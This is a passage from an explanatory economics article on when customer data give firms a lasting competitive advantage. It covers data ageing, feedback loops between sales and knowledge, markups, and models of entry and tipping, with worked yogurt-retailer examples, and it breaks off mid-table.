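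The formula also shows that facts and examples are complements when examples are few and substitutes when they are many. Going from 100 examples to 200 reduces the error by 0.17 percentage points if S is 1% and by 0.40 points if S is 10%, so better facts make extra examples more valuable. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 reduces it by 0.0049 points if S is 1% and by 0.0045 points if S is 10%, so better facts make extra examples slightly less valuable.

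Colla Rizzi concludes that large stores of data matter less as technology matures, and that a rival with better algorithms can then challenge an established firm. But facts and examples are less likely to become substitutes in a fuller version of the model, where the effect of each fact has to be estimated separately. They become substitutes only if the firm observes more than half of the relevant facts about each person. If it observes three quarters, this happens when it has more than two examples for every relevant fact. A firm that observes fewer than half always gains more from extra customers as it learns more about each one.

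The conclusion about algorithms also depends on what S represents. Colla Rizzi uses S for both richer facts about customers and more sophisticated software, since both let a firm get more out of each example. But their effects on competition are very different, because a small firm can hire engineers or rent software but can't obtain a rival's purchase histories that way.

### Firms that offer many services

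If returns to facts increase, a firm that runs a supermarket, a pharmacy and a payment app may predict a person's behaviour better than three separate firms could, even if each of them has as many customers. When the firm adds another service, it gains new facts about people it already knows. It can combine these facts with what it already has only if it can recognise the same person in each service, for example through a single login.

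In the Dutch study, Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues could match people across sources because each survey member had a unique identifier, and they used only people who had agreed to the matching. The medicine records covered 92% of the survey members. The researchers had also planned to use records of mental health care and disability benefits, but dropped them because too few survey members appeared in them. Small firms that want to pool their records may likewise have few customers in common, and no shared way to identify them.

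Competition authorities have already considered this when reviewing mergers. The European Commission considered whether buying Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, would let Google combine health data with its other consumer data and so make it harder for rivals to enter online advertising. When Amazon proposed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion, the US Federal Trade Commission examined whether data that robot vacuum cleaners collect about people's homes would give Amazon an unfair advantage in online retail.

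Such combinations don't always improve predictions. Amazon's forecasts did not improve when it added products, which Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues interpret as a case in which the extra data were not complementary enough. The benefit also depends on what is being predicted. A retailer deciding how many pots of yogurt to order needs to know total demand, and a detailed profile of each shopper may add little to its sales history. Those profiles are more useful for choosing which shopper should receive a yogurt coupon. The advantage of offering many services is therefore likely to be greater in recommendations and targeted advertising than in stock control.

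### Old data lose value

Facts about customers also go out of date. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly this happens with text from the discussion site Reddit. They trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 to predict the next word in posts and comments. They divided text from 2006 to 2018 by date, trained models on each period and tested them on the others. They then calculated how much text from the test period would have produced an equally good model. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was as useful for training as about 50 megabytes of current text.

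Other researchers have found that language models perform worse as their training data ages. In *TimeLMs* (2022), a model trained on Twitter posts up to early 2020 performed up to 13.68% worse on posts from late 2021. *Mind the Gap* (2021) compared models trained on equal amounts of progressively older text and found that the harm from outdated text persisted beyond a gap of two years.

Collecting more old data can't fully make up for its age. Suppose the shop in the earlier example now sells an average of 100 pots of yogurt a day, with a standard deviation of 20, but used to average only 90. Unlimited old records would lead it to estimate 90, which is 10 pots too low. Four days of current records would also leave a typical error of 10 pots, so they are as useful as an unlimited number of old ones. Valavi and colleagues proved a general version of this result.

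A large stock of old data also loses a greater share of its value than a small one. In the yogurt example, four old days are worth two current days, a loss of half, while a hundred old days are worth slightly less than four current days, a loss of 96%. The 50% loss over seven years applies to 100 megabytes of text, and a firm with far more text should expect a larger percentage loss.

Old records can even make an estimate worse. If the shop has 16 current days, its estimate has a typical error of 5 pots. Adding 16 old days and weighting all the days equally raises the error to about 6.1. Giving each old day one sixth the weight of a current day would reduce it to about 4.6, but the shop would have to know roughly how much demand had changed. A shop with only one current day would do better to rely mainly on its old records. This is why Valavi and colleagues advise small firms to build up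 a stock of data and large ones to concentrate on the flow of new data.

Data ages at very different speeds. A companion paper, *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021), estimated how long 100 megabytes of Reddit text on different topics takes to lose half its value. The half-life was 2.8 years for hockey, 3.0 for world news, 4.6 for politics, 14.4 for food and more than 100 for history. The longest figures are extrapolations, since the text covers only about twelve years. The decline also isn't always steady. Political text from 2012 lost most of its value around 2015, as the next US presidential election approached. The figures measure how useful the text is for predicting words, so the half-life for food conversations can't show how long a grocer's yogurt sales records will stay useful.

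### Who gains when data age quickly

Starting early is less of an advantage when data loses value with age. Suppose two firms collect data at the same rate, but one started decades earlier, and records lose half their value every three years. Three years after starting, the newer firm has half as much useful data as the older one, and after six years it has three quarters. If records kept their value forever, the newer firm would still be far behind after six years. Valavi and colleagues argue that a large stock of old data is a weaker barrier to entry than it looks, because a competitor with enough recent data can match or beat it.

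But the competitor has to get enough recent data, most of which comes from current customers. A chain with a thousand shops collects about 200 times as many sales records each week as a retailer with five. If both firms' records age at the same rate, the chain will always have about 200 times as much useful data. The researchers therefore say in the companion paper that fast ageing makes a growing user base more important, which could lead to dominance and concentration.

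Ageing data can also stop a small firm from catching up as both firms collect more. In the earlier table, with an exponent of 0.3, a firm with a million examples led a firm with 10,000 by 1.9 percentage points. If examples never aged and both firms eventually collected a hundred times as many, the lead would shrink to about 0.5 points. If new records only replace old ones that have lost their value, neither firm's predictions improve and the lead stays at 1.9 points.

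## How data and firm size can feed each other

A better prediction is worth more to a firm that applies it to a larger business. A $1 million forecasting system that cuts costs by 1% saves $10 million for a retailer with costs of $1 billion but only $100,000 for one with costs of $10 million. As in the earlier yogurt example, only the larger one buys it. If another $1 million spent on data would cut costs by only a further 0.2%, returns have diminished sharply, but the larger retailer still saves another $2 million, so it buys the data too. Even if more data would improve both retailers' predictions equally, the larger one has reason to buy more of it.

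Larger firms seem to predict more accurately. *The Macroeconomics of Data* (Asriyan and Kohlhas, 2025) compares the revenue forecasts that managers of US companies published between 2002 and 2022 with the companies' actual revenue. It sorts the companies into five groups by number of employees. The squared error fell by 47% of its average with each step up in size, and the difference was greatest between the smallest group and the next. Half the companies in the 2002 sample had more than about 1,000 employees, so the comparison provides little evidence about small firms, such as a retailer with five shops.

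The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for how much each firm's revenue or productivity fluctuated, so it doesn't seem to arise only because large companies' revenue is easier to predict. In a separate survey of finance chiefs, larger firms were also better at forecasting the national economy. This suggests that they have better information, but customer records can't be the whole reason, because a yogurt seller learns little about the national economy from its own sales. Asriyan and Kohlhas point instead to the fixed cost of processing information. In their model, a firm hires a set number of workers to improve its forecasts only if the expected gain exceeds their wages. Firms that are already more productive hire these workers and then grow larger still.

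Firms in that model have to pay for information. Selling goods also produces information as a by-product, which makes possible a data feedback loop in which a firm that sells more collects more data, improves what it offers and so sells more again.

### From sales to knowledge and back

Farboodi and Veldkamp set out this loop in equations. Each firm has to choose a technique, which could be almost any business decision that depends on a prediction. For a yogurt seller, it might be the share of the shelf to give to low-sugar kinds. The closer the choice is to what suits customers that week, the higher the quality of what the firm sells. In the simplest version,

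A = Ā − (a − θ − ε)²,

where A is quality, Ā is the highest quality possible, and a is the firm's choice. The best choice has a lasting part, θ (theta), which the firm can learn about, and a chance part, ε (epsilon), which it can't. Here θ is the average taste for low-sugar yogurt, and ε is that week's unpredictable departure from it.

Production generates data:

n = z × q,

where q is the number of units the firm makes, n is the number of data points it collects, and z is how many it collects per unit. Each data point is a noisy reading of θ. The firm combines them into a forecast, and the precision of that forecast is its "stock of knowledge", Ω (omega). Precision is one divided by the expected squared error, so a firm with an expected squared error of 0.25 has an Ω of 4. The firm does best by choosing its forecast of θ, which gives

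expected quality = Ā − 1/Ω − σ_u²,

where σ_u² is the variance of the chance part. Higher expected quality makes each unit more valuable, so the firm produces more and collects more data.

Knowledge also wears out because θ drifts. If the firm neither buys nor sells data, its stock in the next period is

next Ω = 1/(ρ²/Ω + σ_θ²) + n/σ_ε².

The first term is what remains of the old knowledge, and the second adds the new data. Each data point counts for less when its noise, σ_ε², is greater. Here ρ (rho), which was a correlation in the previous section, is the share of θ's deviation from its average that carries over to the next period, and σ_θ² is the variance of the new drift. Suppose ρ is 1 and σ_θ² is 0.1. If a firm has an Ω of 1, drift raises its squared error from 1 to 1.1, so it loses 9% of its knowledge. If it has an Ω of 4, its squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and it loses 29%.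 Similarly, a large stock of old sales records loses a greater share of its value than a small one.

### Fast growth, slow growth and the trap

The following numbers are invented but follow the equations. The best quality a firm can expect, after allowing for chance, is 1, so expected quality is 1 − 1/Ω. The firm considers only current profit and makes two units for each point of expected quality. Each unit adds 1 to its knowledge, and drift is the same as in the last example.

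| Stock of knowledge (Ω) | Expected quality | Units made, and knowledge gained | Knowledge lost to drift | Net change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.14 | +0.26 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.14 | +0.36 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.67 | −0.07 |

Knowledge has diminishing returns in quality throughout. Raising Ω from 1 to 1.25 adds 0.20 to quality, but going from 1.25 to 1.5 adds only 0.13. The firm earns money on quality multiplied by units, however, and because both rise, that product increases by 0.08 in the first step and 0.14 in the second. The firm therefore gets increasing returns from data even though its predictions have diminishing returns, because it applies each improvement to a larger output.

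The last column shows that between an Ω of 1.25 and 2, the firm's knowledge grows faster the more it has. Growth then slows and stops at an Ω of about 4.9, where new data only replace the knowledge lost to drift. Farboodi and Veldkamp call this path S-shaped. They expect many firms to stay small and short of data, some to pass through the period of fast growth, and few to stay in between for long.

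Below an Ω of about 1.05, the firm in the example loses knowledge faster than it gains it. It knows too little to make valuable goods, so it produces little and learns little from production. A data-poor firm can escape this trap by buying data, as new firms in the model do, but it can't buy everything at once. Farboodi and Veldkamp include an adjustment cost for the computers, staff and management time a firm needs to start relying on data.

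A latecomer also faces lower prices. When every firm is short of data, good products are scarce and expensive, and the high price encourages firms to produce and learn. A firm that enters after the others have learned has to sell its poor early products in a market full of good ones, so it grows more slowly than they did.

The proof of S-shaped growth holds only under certain conditions, including a high enough product price and a low enough adjustment cost. For other values, diminishing returns outweigh the feedback loop at every size, and a small firm grows fastest at the start. Farboodi and Veldkamp leave measuring the effect on the spread of firm sizes to future work.

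The loop also depends on z, the data collected per unit. If the firm with an Ω of 1.25 recorded twice as much about each sale, its knowledge would grow by 0.66 instead of 0.26. *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (2019), by Farboodi and Veldkamp with Roxana Mihet and Thomas Philippon, contains an early sketch of the model. It concludes that data make firm sizes more unequal, because large firms generate more data, but that a small firm that is good at using data can overtake a traditional large one if it can finance its early losses. In the 2026 model z is fixed. If firms could pay to raise it, Farboodi and Veldkamp expect that large ones would gain more, since they have more transactions to record.

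### Selling at a loss to get data

The firm in the first row of the table makes nothing because it considers only current profit. A firm that looks further ahead may produce at a loss, since each sale gives it data it can use later. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that if a firm's products would have negative value without data, for instance because they do more harm than good, the firm must expect a loss before it can expect a profit. They compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its early days. The comparison is loose because Amazon was also building warehouses and a reputation, and the model can't show how much of the loss paid for data.

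The same reasoning, taken to its limit, explains free apps. A firm may produce even at a price of zero if it can sell or use the data it gets from each customer. Farboodi and Veldkamp call this data barter, and in their model every sale involves some of it, because a firm that values data will charge slightly less to make more sales. A supermarket's loyalty-card discount is an example. A large firm that already has plenty of data learns less from the next sale than a small one does, but it may still offer a larger discount to get the data, because it applies what it learns to more units.

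How much customers get for their data depends on competition. *The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, 2026) finds that a firm with a markup of μ gives customers a discount of only 1/μ dollars for each dollar's worth of data, or 80 cents at a markup of 1.25. The paper puts the value of data missing from official statistics at about 1.5% of US GDP, whereas Farboodi and Veldkamp's calibration gives 3% to 6% for 2003 to 2018. Both estimates are based on how accurately companies forecast their revenue, so the gap shows how much the results depend on the rest of the model.

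### Why diminishing returns win in the end

The feedback loop can't continue forever, because a firm's error can't fall below zero. In the example, a firm that knew θ exactly would have a quality of 1, only a quarter more than a firm with an Ω of 5. Chance is a second limit, because past sales can't predict ε. Data could keep an economy growing indefinitely only if a perfect forecast made infinite output possible and nothing relevant to production were random. Farboodi and Veldkamp find neither condition believable.

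Their calibration to the US economy suggests that the limit on what data can add to GDP is getting closer. Without any data, GDP would have been 12% lower in 2003 and 22% lower in 2018. With unlimited data, it would have been almost 30% higher in 2003, but only 12% higher in 2018. The calibration uses a single representative firm, so it can't show whether large or small firms have more left to gain.

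Research is an exception. If a firm uses data to design better products, and each improvement builds on the last, quality has no upper limit and data can sustain growth. A retailer that uses sales records only to plan its orders will eventually run out of mistakes to correct, but it may keep improving if it also uses them to develop new products, such as yogurts.

Firms in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model take prices as given, so it can explain why some stay small but can't show whether successful ones could overcharge. The loop can run without customers switching sellers, because better quality makes production more profitable and so the firm produces more. Studying whether a leader could hold off a rival that is also learning requires models with a few competing firms.

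Farboodi and Veldkamp consider one way data could do harm. If firms use data partly to take customers from each other, for example through better-aimed advertising, each firm ignores the loss it causes the rest, so the economy produces too much data and too many goods. Asriyan and Kohlhas add another harm, using a model where each firm has power over the price of its own product. Better information helps a firm set the right scale of production, but it also helps the firm charge each customer closer to the most that customer would pay. They estimate that without the improvement in firms' information since the early 2000s, US productivity would have been 5.3% to 6.7% lower in 2022, but households' welfare would have been only 0.1% to 2.1% lower.

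### Cheaper capital for large firms

Data can also help large firms through their investors. In *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms*, Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2018) propose that investors became better at predicting large firms' earnings, which would let those firms raise money more cheaply and grow. This could help explain why the top 5% of listed US firms raised their share of revenue from 57% to 67% over about three decades. A common alternative explanation is that large firms raise money more cheaply because they are safer. But small firms' earnings had not become more volatile relative to those of large firms, so a difference in safety could not explain why the gap grew.

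In one model, investors can process only a limited amount of data and choose which firms to study. They value a share less when they are less sure what it will pay, so uncertainty raises a firm's cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract investment. Faster computers let investors analyse more of the data available on a large firm with a long history, but help little with a small young firm that has little data to analyse. As computers improve, the large firm's cost of capital therefore falls first. It then invests more and grows, which generates more data about it.

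Size can also raise a firm's cost of capital, because investors who hold a lot of one firm's shares want extra compensation for the risk. In the simulation, the effect of data is stronger at first. The large firm's cost of capital falls from around 50% of its expected earnings per share to nearly 1%, while the small firm's falls only after it has built up a track record. The two costs then converge. When Begenau and colleagues froze computing power at its 1985 level, the large firm's growth steadily slowed. When they gave investors unlimited histories of small firms to study, those firms caught up quickly. The lasting difference in size therefore requires both improving computers and a shortage of data about small firms.

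The model shows what could happen. The researchers chose limits on available data that constrained only the small firm, for about a decade, "to give our mechanism a shot at meaningful results". Small firms in the model are just young firms, and their disadvantage ends as they age. The model does not describe a family grocer that has had five shops for forty years, or any firm that never sells shares.

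### When markups rise without more market power

Data could help firms extract more money from customers or help them make better decisions, two opposing views that De Ridder (2024) describes in a discussion of *Data and Markups* (Eeckhout and Veldkamp, 2024). *Data and Markups* shows that markups alone can't settle the matter, though economists might expect to see the effect there if data make some firms larger and more profitable. Its model fixes each firm's power over price, meaning how far the price falls when the firm sells one more unit, and varies only the firm's data. Eeckhout and Veldkamp call that assumption "surely wrong", but it guarantees that any change in markups in the model comes from something other than a change in power over price.

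A firm in the model produces

output = (expected price − marginal cost) / (risk + power over price),

where risk is the firm's uncertainty about the price it will get, multiplied by how much it costs the firm to bear uncertainty. More data reduce risk, so the firm produces more, the price falls and the markup falls with it. But a firm that is surer of its sales also invests more in equipment that lowers its marginal cost. The price then falls by less than the cost, and the markup rises. Which effect is stronger depends on how costly risk is and how much the investment saves.

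Data have a more distinctive effect on what a firm chooses to sell. Suppose a dairy makes two flavours of yogurt, which each cost $1 a pot to make. Every week one flavour is in fashion and sells for $1.50, while the other sells for $1.10. Without data, the dairy makes 50 pots of each, takes in $130 on costs of $100 and has a markup of 1.30. With data, it can tell which flavour will be in fashion, so it makes 80 pots of that flavour and 20 of the other. If prices stay the same, it takes in $142 and its markup rises to 1.42. The average markup on the two products is still 1.30, so an economist would find the large increase in the firm's accounts but not in the markups on individual products.

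The same thing happens across an industry, because well-informed firms tend to be both large and profitable, and they count for more in a weighted average. Take two firms with costs of $100 million each and sales of $110 million and $190 million. Their average markup is 1.50 when weighted by costs and about 1.61 when weighted by sales. In US data, the gap between these two averages has widened since the early 1980s. In a revised version of the paper, Eeckhout and Veldkamp report that their calibrated model can account for 82% of the widening between 2010 and 2020. But other causes could produce the same pattern, because the gap grows whenever markups become more unequal, including when some firms gain real power over prices.

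Data that customers provide along with money distorts the figures in the other direction. If a pot costs a shop 80 cents and sells for $1.00, the measured markup is 1.25. If the sale also gives the shop data worth 10 cents, the shop has received 1.375 times its cost. A firm that cuts prices to collect data can therefore look more competitive than it is.

Eeckhout and Veldkamp also find that power over price does more harm when firms are well informed. Suppose the expected price exceeds marginal cost by $10 and the firm's power over price is 1 in the formula above. If risk is 9, the firm makes one unit, 10% less than it would without that power. If data reduce risk to 1, it makes five units, but it would make ten without that power. In this example, better forecasts raise output fivefold, but the share of output lost to market power rises from 10% to 50%.

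## When a lead in data survives competition

A firm that learns from its own sales can still lose its lead, because rivals learn too. Whether it stays ahead depends on whether a rival can afford to win enough customers to catch up. Economists have modelled this contest and reached different conclusions, partly because they assume different things about how firms can attract customers.

### How much better an entrant has to be

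*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models an incumbent and an entrant that both improve their products with customer data. In each period the firms set prices, and every customer buys from the firm that offers the better deal. Each product has a stand-alone value, which does not depend on data, and an extra value from learning, which grows until nothing is left to learn. The simplest version has only across-user learning, in which a firm pools data from all its customers to improve the product for everyone. Google Maps does this when it uses drivers' movements to predict traffic.

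Suppose two firms deliver weekly boxes of yogurt and choose the flavours by predicting what people will like. Each firm spends $300 a year to supply one customer. Learning adds nothing to the value of a year's boxes when a firm has no data, $40 when it has served the market for one year, $60 after two years and $70 after three or more. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. The numbers are invented, but the results below follow from Hagiu and Wright's formula. When both firms have the same learning curve, it amounts to

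edge needed = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [f(N_I + j) − f(N_E + j)].

N_I and N_E are the years of data the incumbent and the entrant already have, and f is the value learning adds. δ (delta) is what a dollar received next year is worth today, and the sum runs over this year (j = 0) and all later years. The edge is how much more the entrant's boxes must be worth each year, leaving learning aside, for the entrant to win the market.

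If an incumbent has one year of data and an entrant has none, both are on the steep part of the curve. If the incumbent keeps the market, learning will add $40 this year, $60 next year and $70 a year after that. If the entrant takes over, learning will add nothing this year, then $40, then $60, and $70 a year after that. The incumbent is ahead by $40, $20 and $10 in the first three years and by nothing afterwards. That lead is worth $66.10 in today's money, or $6.61 a year forever.

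| Incumbent's data | Entrant's data | Incumbent's lead from learning today | Edge the entrant needs each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | $40 | $6.61 |
| 2 years | 1 year | $20 | $2.90 |
| 3 years | 2 years | $10 | $1.00 |
| 3 years | None | $70 | $10.51 |

In the first three rows, the incumbent is one year ahead, but that lead protects it much less on the flat part of the curve. Even an entrant with no data can beat an incumbent that has learned everything if the entrant's boxes are worth $10.51 more for some other reason, such as better yogurt.

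### Why firms sell below cost

The entrant can win with a small edge because it can charge a low price to compensate customers for a worse product while it learns. Suppose the incumbent has one year of data, the entrant has none, and the entrant's better yogurt gives it an edge of $10 a year. The incumbent offers its boxes at cost. Even with that edge, the entrant's boxes are worth $30 less to customers in the first year, so it has to sell them at $30 below cost. Its boxes then improve, while the incumbent has no customers to learn from. The entrant can charge $10 above cost in the second year, $30 in the third and $40 from then on.

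When the contest is closer, the incumbent also offers to sell below cost. With an edge of only $8, the entrant would still win, but the incumbent could secure the market for good by keeping it for one more year. The incumbent would therefore be willing to sell at about $136 below cost, and the entrant would have to sell at about $168 below cost to beat that offer. Since nobody accepts the incumbent's offer, the incumbent loses nothing by making it, but the offer takes away much of the entrant's profit.

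Hagiu and Wright prove that this competition is efficient, meaning that the firm that creates more total value for itself and its customers wins. An incumbent doesn't keep the market merely because it started first. But customers may get little of the value the winner creates. In the example with a $10 edge, learning makes the entrant's boxes $70 better between the first year and the fourth, and the price rises by the same amount. Customers' only alternative is the incumbent's box, which has stopped improving, so the entrant can charge for the full improvement.

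The efficiency result depends on some generous assumptions. The entrant must be able to finance its early losses, which may be difficult if investors charge young firms more for capital. Both firms must also expect to compete indefinitely. If the model instead ends on a known date, an incumbent with more data wins too often when both firms have the same learning curve, which flattens as data accumulate. Because customers in the model agree about which box is better, one firm always gets all of them. Real customers have different tastes, so the model isn't evidence that a lead in data would make one firm take a whole market.

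### When the learning curves differ

An entrant with better methods may not need better yogurt to win the market. Suppose its learning adds $40 after one year, $70 after two and $90 after three or more, while the incumbent has already reached its limit of $70. After discounting later years, the entrant's learning is worth the equivalent of $74.88 a year. That is more than $70, so the entrant can win even though its boxes start out $70 worse. It can afford a bigger discount than the incumbent because it has more to gain from each new customer, even though the incumbent has more data.

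Some products need a lot of data before learning improves them. If a new technique brings both firms closer to that point, it helps the incumbent, which will get there first and can now benefit from its lead sooner. But if learning is already improving both firms' products, a technique that moves both closer to the limit of that improvement helps the entrant, because the incumbent has fewer years left to be ahead.

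The relevant curve shows how value to customers rises with more data, and it can have a different shape from the curve for accuracy. *Is knowledge power?* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) gives the example of software that warns drivers of collisions. A moderate amount of driving data might make it 90% accurate, while reaching 99.99% might take far more. The later gains look small on a graph of accuracy, but they could make the software safe enough to use. By contrast, a thermostat soon learns what temperature its owner likes, and further improvements are worth little. Hagiu and Wright think this helps explain why Nest, which made the first smart thermostat, now has strong competitors.

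### Learning about one customer creates a switching cost

A thermostat relies mostly on within-user learning, in which a firm uses a customer's past behaviour to improve the product for that customer alone. Suppose the yogurt firms learn only in this way, and a customer has bought from the incumbent for three years. If she switched, the new firm's boxes would suit her less well at first, and she would lose $70 of value in the first year, $30 in the second and $10 in the third, or about $105 in today's money. This loss is a switching cost, and it grows as she keeps buying from the same firm.

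The incumbent has no such advantage with people who have never bought yogurt boxes, because neither firm knows their tastes. Within-user learning therefore helps a firm keep its customers but not win new ones. In a 2024 presentation, *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu applied the same reasoning to companies that rent a customised language model. The model improves as a company's employees use it, which makes it harder for the company to change supplier, but what the model learns about that company does not improve the general model for everyone else.

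The entrant needs the same edge as before to win a particular customer, but the winning firm makes less profit than it would with across-user learning. A customer who looks ahead knows that buying from the winner will make her more dependent on it, while buying from its rival would give her a better alternative next year. The winner therefore has to offer her a lower price today, which a customer who ignores the future would not get. With across-user learning, one customer's purchase barely affects how much either firm learns, so she has no reason to ask for a lower price.

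### When customers have to guess what others will do

A product has a network effect if its value to one user depends on how many others use it. Across-user learning doesn't always create the kind of network effect that makes customers guess what others will choose. If this year's boxes depend only on data from earlier years and customers can switch freely, each customer can compare the two boxes on offer without having to guess.

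This changes if the boxes improve during the year in which people are using them. Customers then want to join the firm that most others will join. When the incumbent has one year of data and the entrant has none, the entrant needs an edge of only $2.90 if customers settle on the choice that is best for them as a group. It needs $9.51 if they expect everyone else to stay with the incumbent whenever staying is reasonable. The incumbent can therefore keep the market even when all customers would be better off switching together. The same problem arises with products that people buy once and use for years, such as apps, because buyers have to guess which one will attract more users later.

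Across-user and within-user learning together can also create a network effect, even when the product is free. A user who tries a less popular search engine for a while gives up some of the benefit of a long history with one firm, so she wants to start with the firm whose product other people's data will improve most. Hagiu and Wright conclude that Google probably benefits from a network effect even though switching to Bing costs no money.

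In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones. A new messaging service has to persuade people's friends to move, while a newcomer can sometimes buy the data it needs, which Hagiu notes is easier than acquiring users.

### A model in which the leader stops innovating

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Their two firms charge a fixed price, which can be zero if advertisers pay, and compete only on quality. They take turns to invest in improvements, and the firm that had more customers in the previous period can improve its product more cheaply. For a firm with a share D of the customers, raising quality by x costs

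γx²/2 + αx(1 − D).

γ (gamma) measures how difficult innovation is for any firm. α, which was the exponent of a learning curve earlier, here measures how much a lack of user data raises the cost. Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.4 and a full period's revenue from the whole market is 1. A firm with 80% of the customers pays 0.036 to raise quality by 0.2, while its rival with 20% pays 0.084.

A firm with a small lead can therefore extend it more cheaply than its rival can close it. As its quality improves, it attracts more customers, and their data reduce its costs further. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that this process almost always leads to tipping, a move towards a single dominant firm. In the model, both firms have customers as long as their difference in quality is between −1 and 1, a range of 2. With the values above and 30 periods of competition, one firm takes the whole market at some point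 unless the starting difference lies within a range of less than 0.13. With more periods, that range shrinks towards zero.

Once the market has tipped, the smaller firm stops investing because it knows that the leader can use its data to match any improvement at a lower cost. The leader stops too, because it already has all the customers and would gain no revenue from a better product. Prices can't rise in the model, so the main harm is this loss of innovation. In a version where quality declines unless firms maintain it, the leader continues to invest, but only a little.

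A new firm that also relies on user data starts with none and faces the highest cost of innovation. If its technology is no better than the incumbent's, it must win more than half the customers with its first product, or the market will tip back to the incumbent. It can survive with a smaller share only if its technology is substantially better, so some firms with better technology will not enter. An incumbent may buy such a firm and combine the technology with its own data, but this doesn't add a competitor to the market.

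Dominance can also spread from one market to another. Prüfer and Schottmüller call two markets connected if user data from one make it cheaper to innovate in the other. A firm that dominates online maps, for example, might use its data on people's journeys to improve a hotel-booking service. If entry isn't too expensive, the firm can take over the second market and use the additional data to enter a third.

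### The role of prices

Both models end with one firm serving all or most of the customers. They differ in whether a better entrant can displace the incumbent, which depends mainly on whether firms can use low prices to attract customers and gain their data. Hagiu and Wright show this by setting prices to zero in their model of across-user learning, so that customers choose whichever product is better today. In the yogurt example, an entrant facing an incumbent with one year of data would then need an edge of $40 instead of $6.61, so the incumbent could keep the market even if the entrant would create far more value over time.

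Prüfer and Schottmüller assume that prices are fixed, so a challenger can't offer today's users a share of the profit that their data would bring later. The challenger can attract users only by investing in quality, which costs it more than it costs the leader.

Innovation falls for a different reason. Firms in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model have to pay for each improvement, and they stop when improving no longer brings in customers. Firms in Hagiu and Wright's model improve automatically as they sell, so that model can't show whether a leader would decide to stop innovating.

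Prüfer and Schottmüller also assume that quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that if it had one, the leader would eventually run out of improvements, and a smaller rival that kept some customers would catch up. That would probably happen with yogurt forecasts, because some of their error can't be removed. Hagiu and Wright's main results, however, hold even when learning can continue forever, so a better entrant can win in their model without such a limit.

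Competition between grocers is therefore closer to Hagiu and Wright's model, because a grocer can cut its prices and there is a limit to how much its forecasts can improve. Competition between free online services is closer to Prüfer and Schottmüller's. A new search engine can't undercut a price of zero unless it pays people to use it, and it may keep improving for many years.

### Using data to get more from customers

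Firms in both models use data to improve their products, but a firm can also use data to find out how much each customer is willing to pay. In the model in *Data and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024), the effect on competition depends on which of these the firm does. Each firm decides how good a deal to offer, and better data increase the revenue it can earn per customer from any given deal. Each customer is then worth more, so the firm has a reason to compete harder. But data can also change how much revenue the firm loses when it offers a better deal.

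If serving customers better adds no fixed cost, data lead a firm to offer better deals when they reduce the percentage of revenue per customer that it gives up by making its offer slightly more generous. Suppose a firm selling yogurt boxes earns $10 per customer after costs. A $1 discount takes 10% of that. If better predictions make the boxes worth $10 more to each customer, the firm could earn $20 per customer while leaving customers as well off as before, and the same discount would take only 5%. The firm can therefore afford to offer better deals to win customers.

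Price discrimination has the opposite effect in their example of a supermarket where people do all their shopping. Suppose each product is worth between nothing and $10 to a shopper, with every value equally likely, and ignore the supermarket's costs. At a list price of $5, she buys half the products and the supermarket earns an average of $2.50 per product on its shelves. At $4, she buys 60% of them and it earns $2.40, so the price cut reduces its revenue by only 4%. Now suppose the supermarket learns from her loyalty card what every product is worth to her. For each product she values below the list price, it can send her a coupon that lowers the price to exactly what she would pay. It then earns $3.75 per product with a list price of $5 and $3.20 with a list price of $4. The same cut now reduces its revenue by about 15%, so it has less reason to lower its prices for everyone.

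Other uses of data have less obvious effects. Insurers can use data from cars to confirm that a customer drives carefully, which allows them to offer fuller cover without encouraging recklessness. De Cornière and Taylor find that this use of data generally makes insurers compete harder. Targeted advertising could strengthen or weaken competition, depending on whether users dislike the adverts and how targeting changes advertisers' demand. Their model leaves out some kinds of price discrimination. For example, if two shops use data to offer special prices to each other's nearest customers, they can end up competing harder.

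A leading firm's data is more likely to protect its position if the firm uses it in ways that benefit customers. Improving its product attracts more customers and brings in more data, which may discourage others from entering. If the firm uses data mainly to charge more, its offer becomes less attractive. In an interview for PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative*, Taylor said that this would break the feedback loop, and de Cornière advised competition authorities not to accuse a firm of excluding rivals and exploiting customers at the same time. A firm could still improve its product until rivals leave and then use its data to raise prices.

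### Buying the data instead

A challenger wouldn't need to sell below cost if it could buy the data it lacked. Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, surveys research on competition in the markets for training data, input data and predictions, and concludes that trade in data between firms is a key factor in whether market power arises and persists. A leader's advantage should be temporary if firms can buy data from each other, but it can grow if the leader refuses to sell or no workable market exists.

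Gans argues that training data mainly affect entry, while input data affect how strongly firms compete after entry. A new yogurt-box firm that can't get customers' past ratings to train its model may never start. If it does start, its predictions will be worse than the incumbent's, even with an equally good model, if only the incumbent knows which flavours each person recently finished or threw away. Firms that control training data, input data and the final product may be especially hard to challenge, because a newcomer would have to compete in all three markets at once.

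This distinction helps explain why economists and policy researchers disagree about whether data are a barrier to entry. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2025) argues that data are not currently a barrier in generative AI because developers can get training data from open sources or buy them. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data are generated and who can use them, with Google's search business as the main example. Both could be right, because Abbott and Marar write about training data and Radsch mainly about data that users have yet to generate.

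### Conditions for a lasting lead

The table combines the results of these models with practical examples, most of them from Hagiu and Wright. Few markets will fit the same column in every row.

| Condition | A lead tends to last if | A lead tends to fade if |
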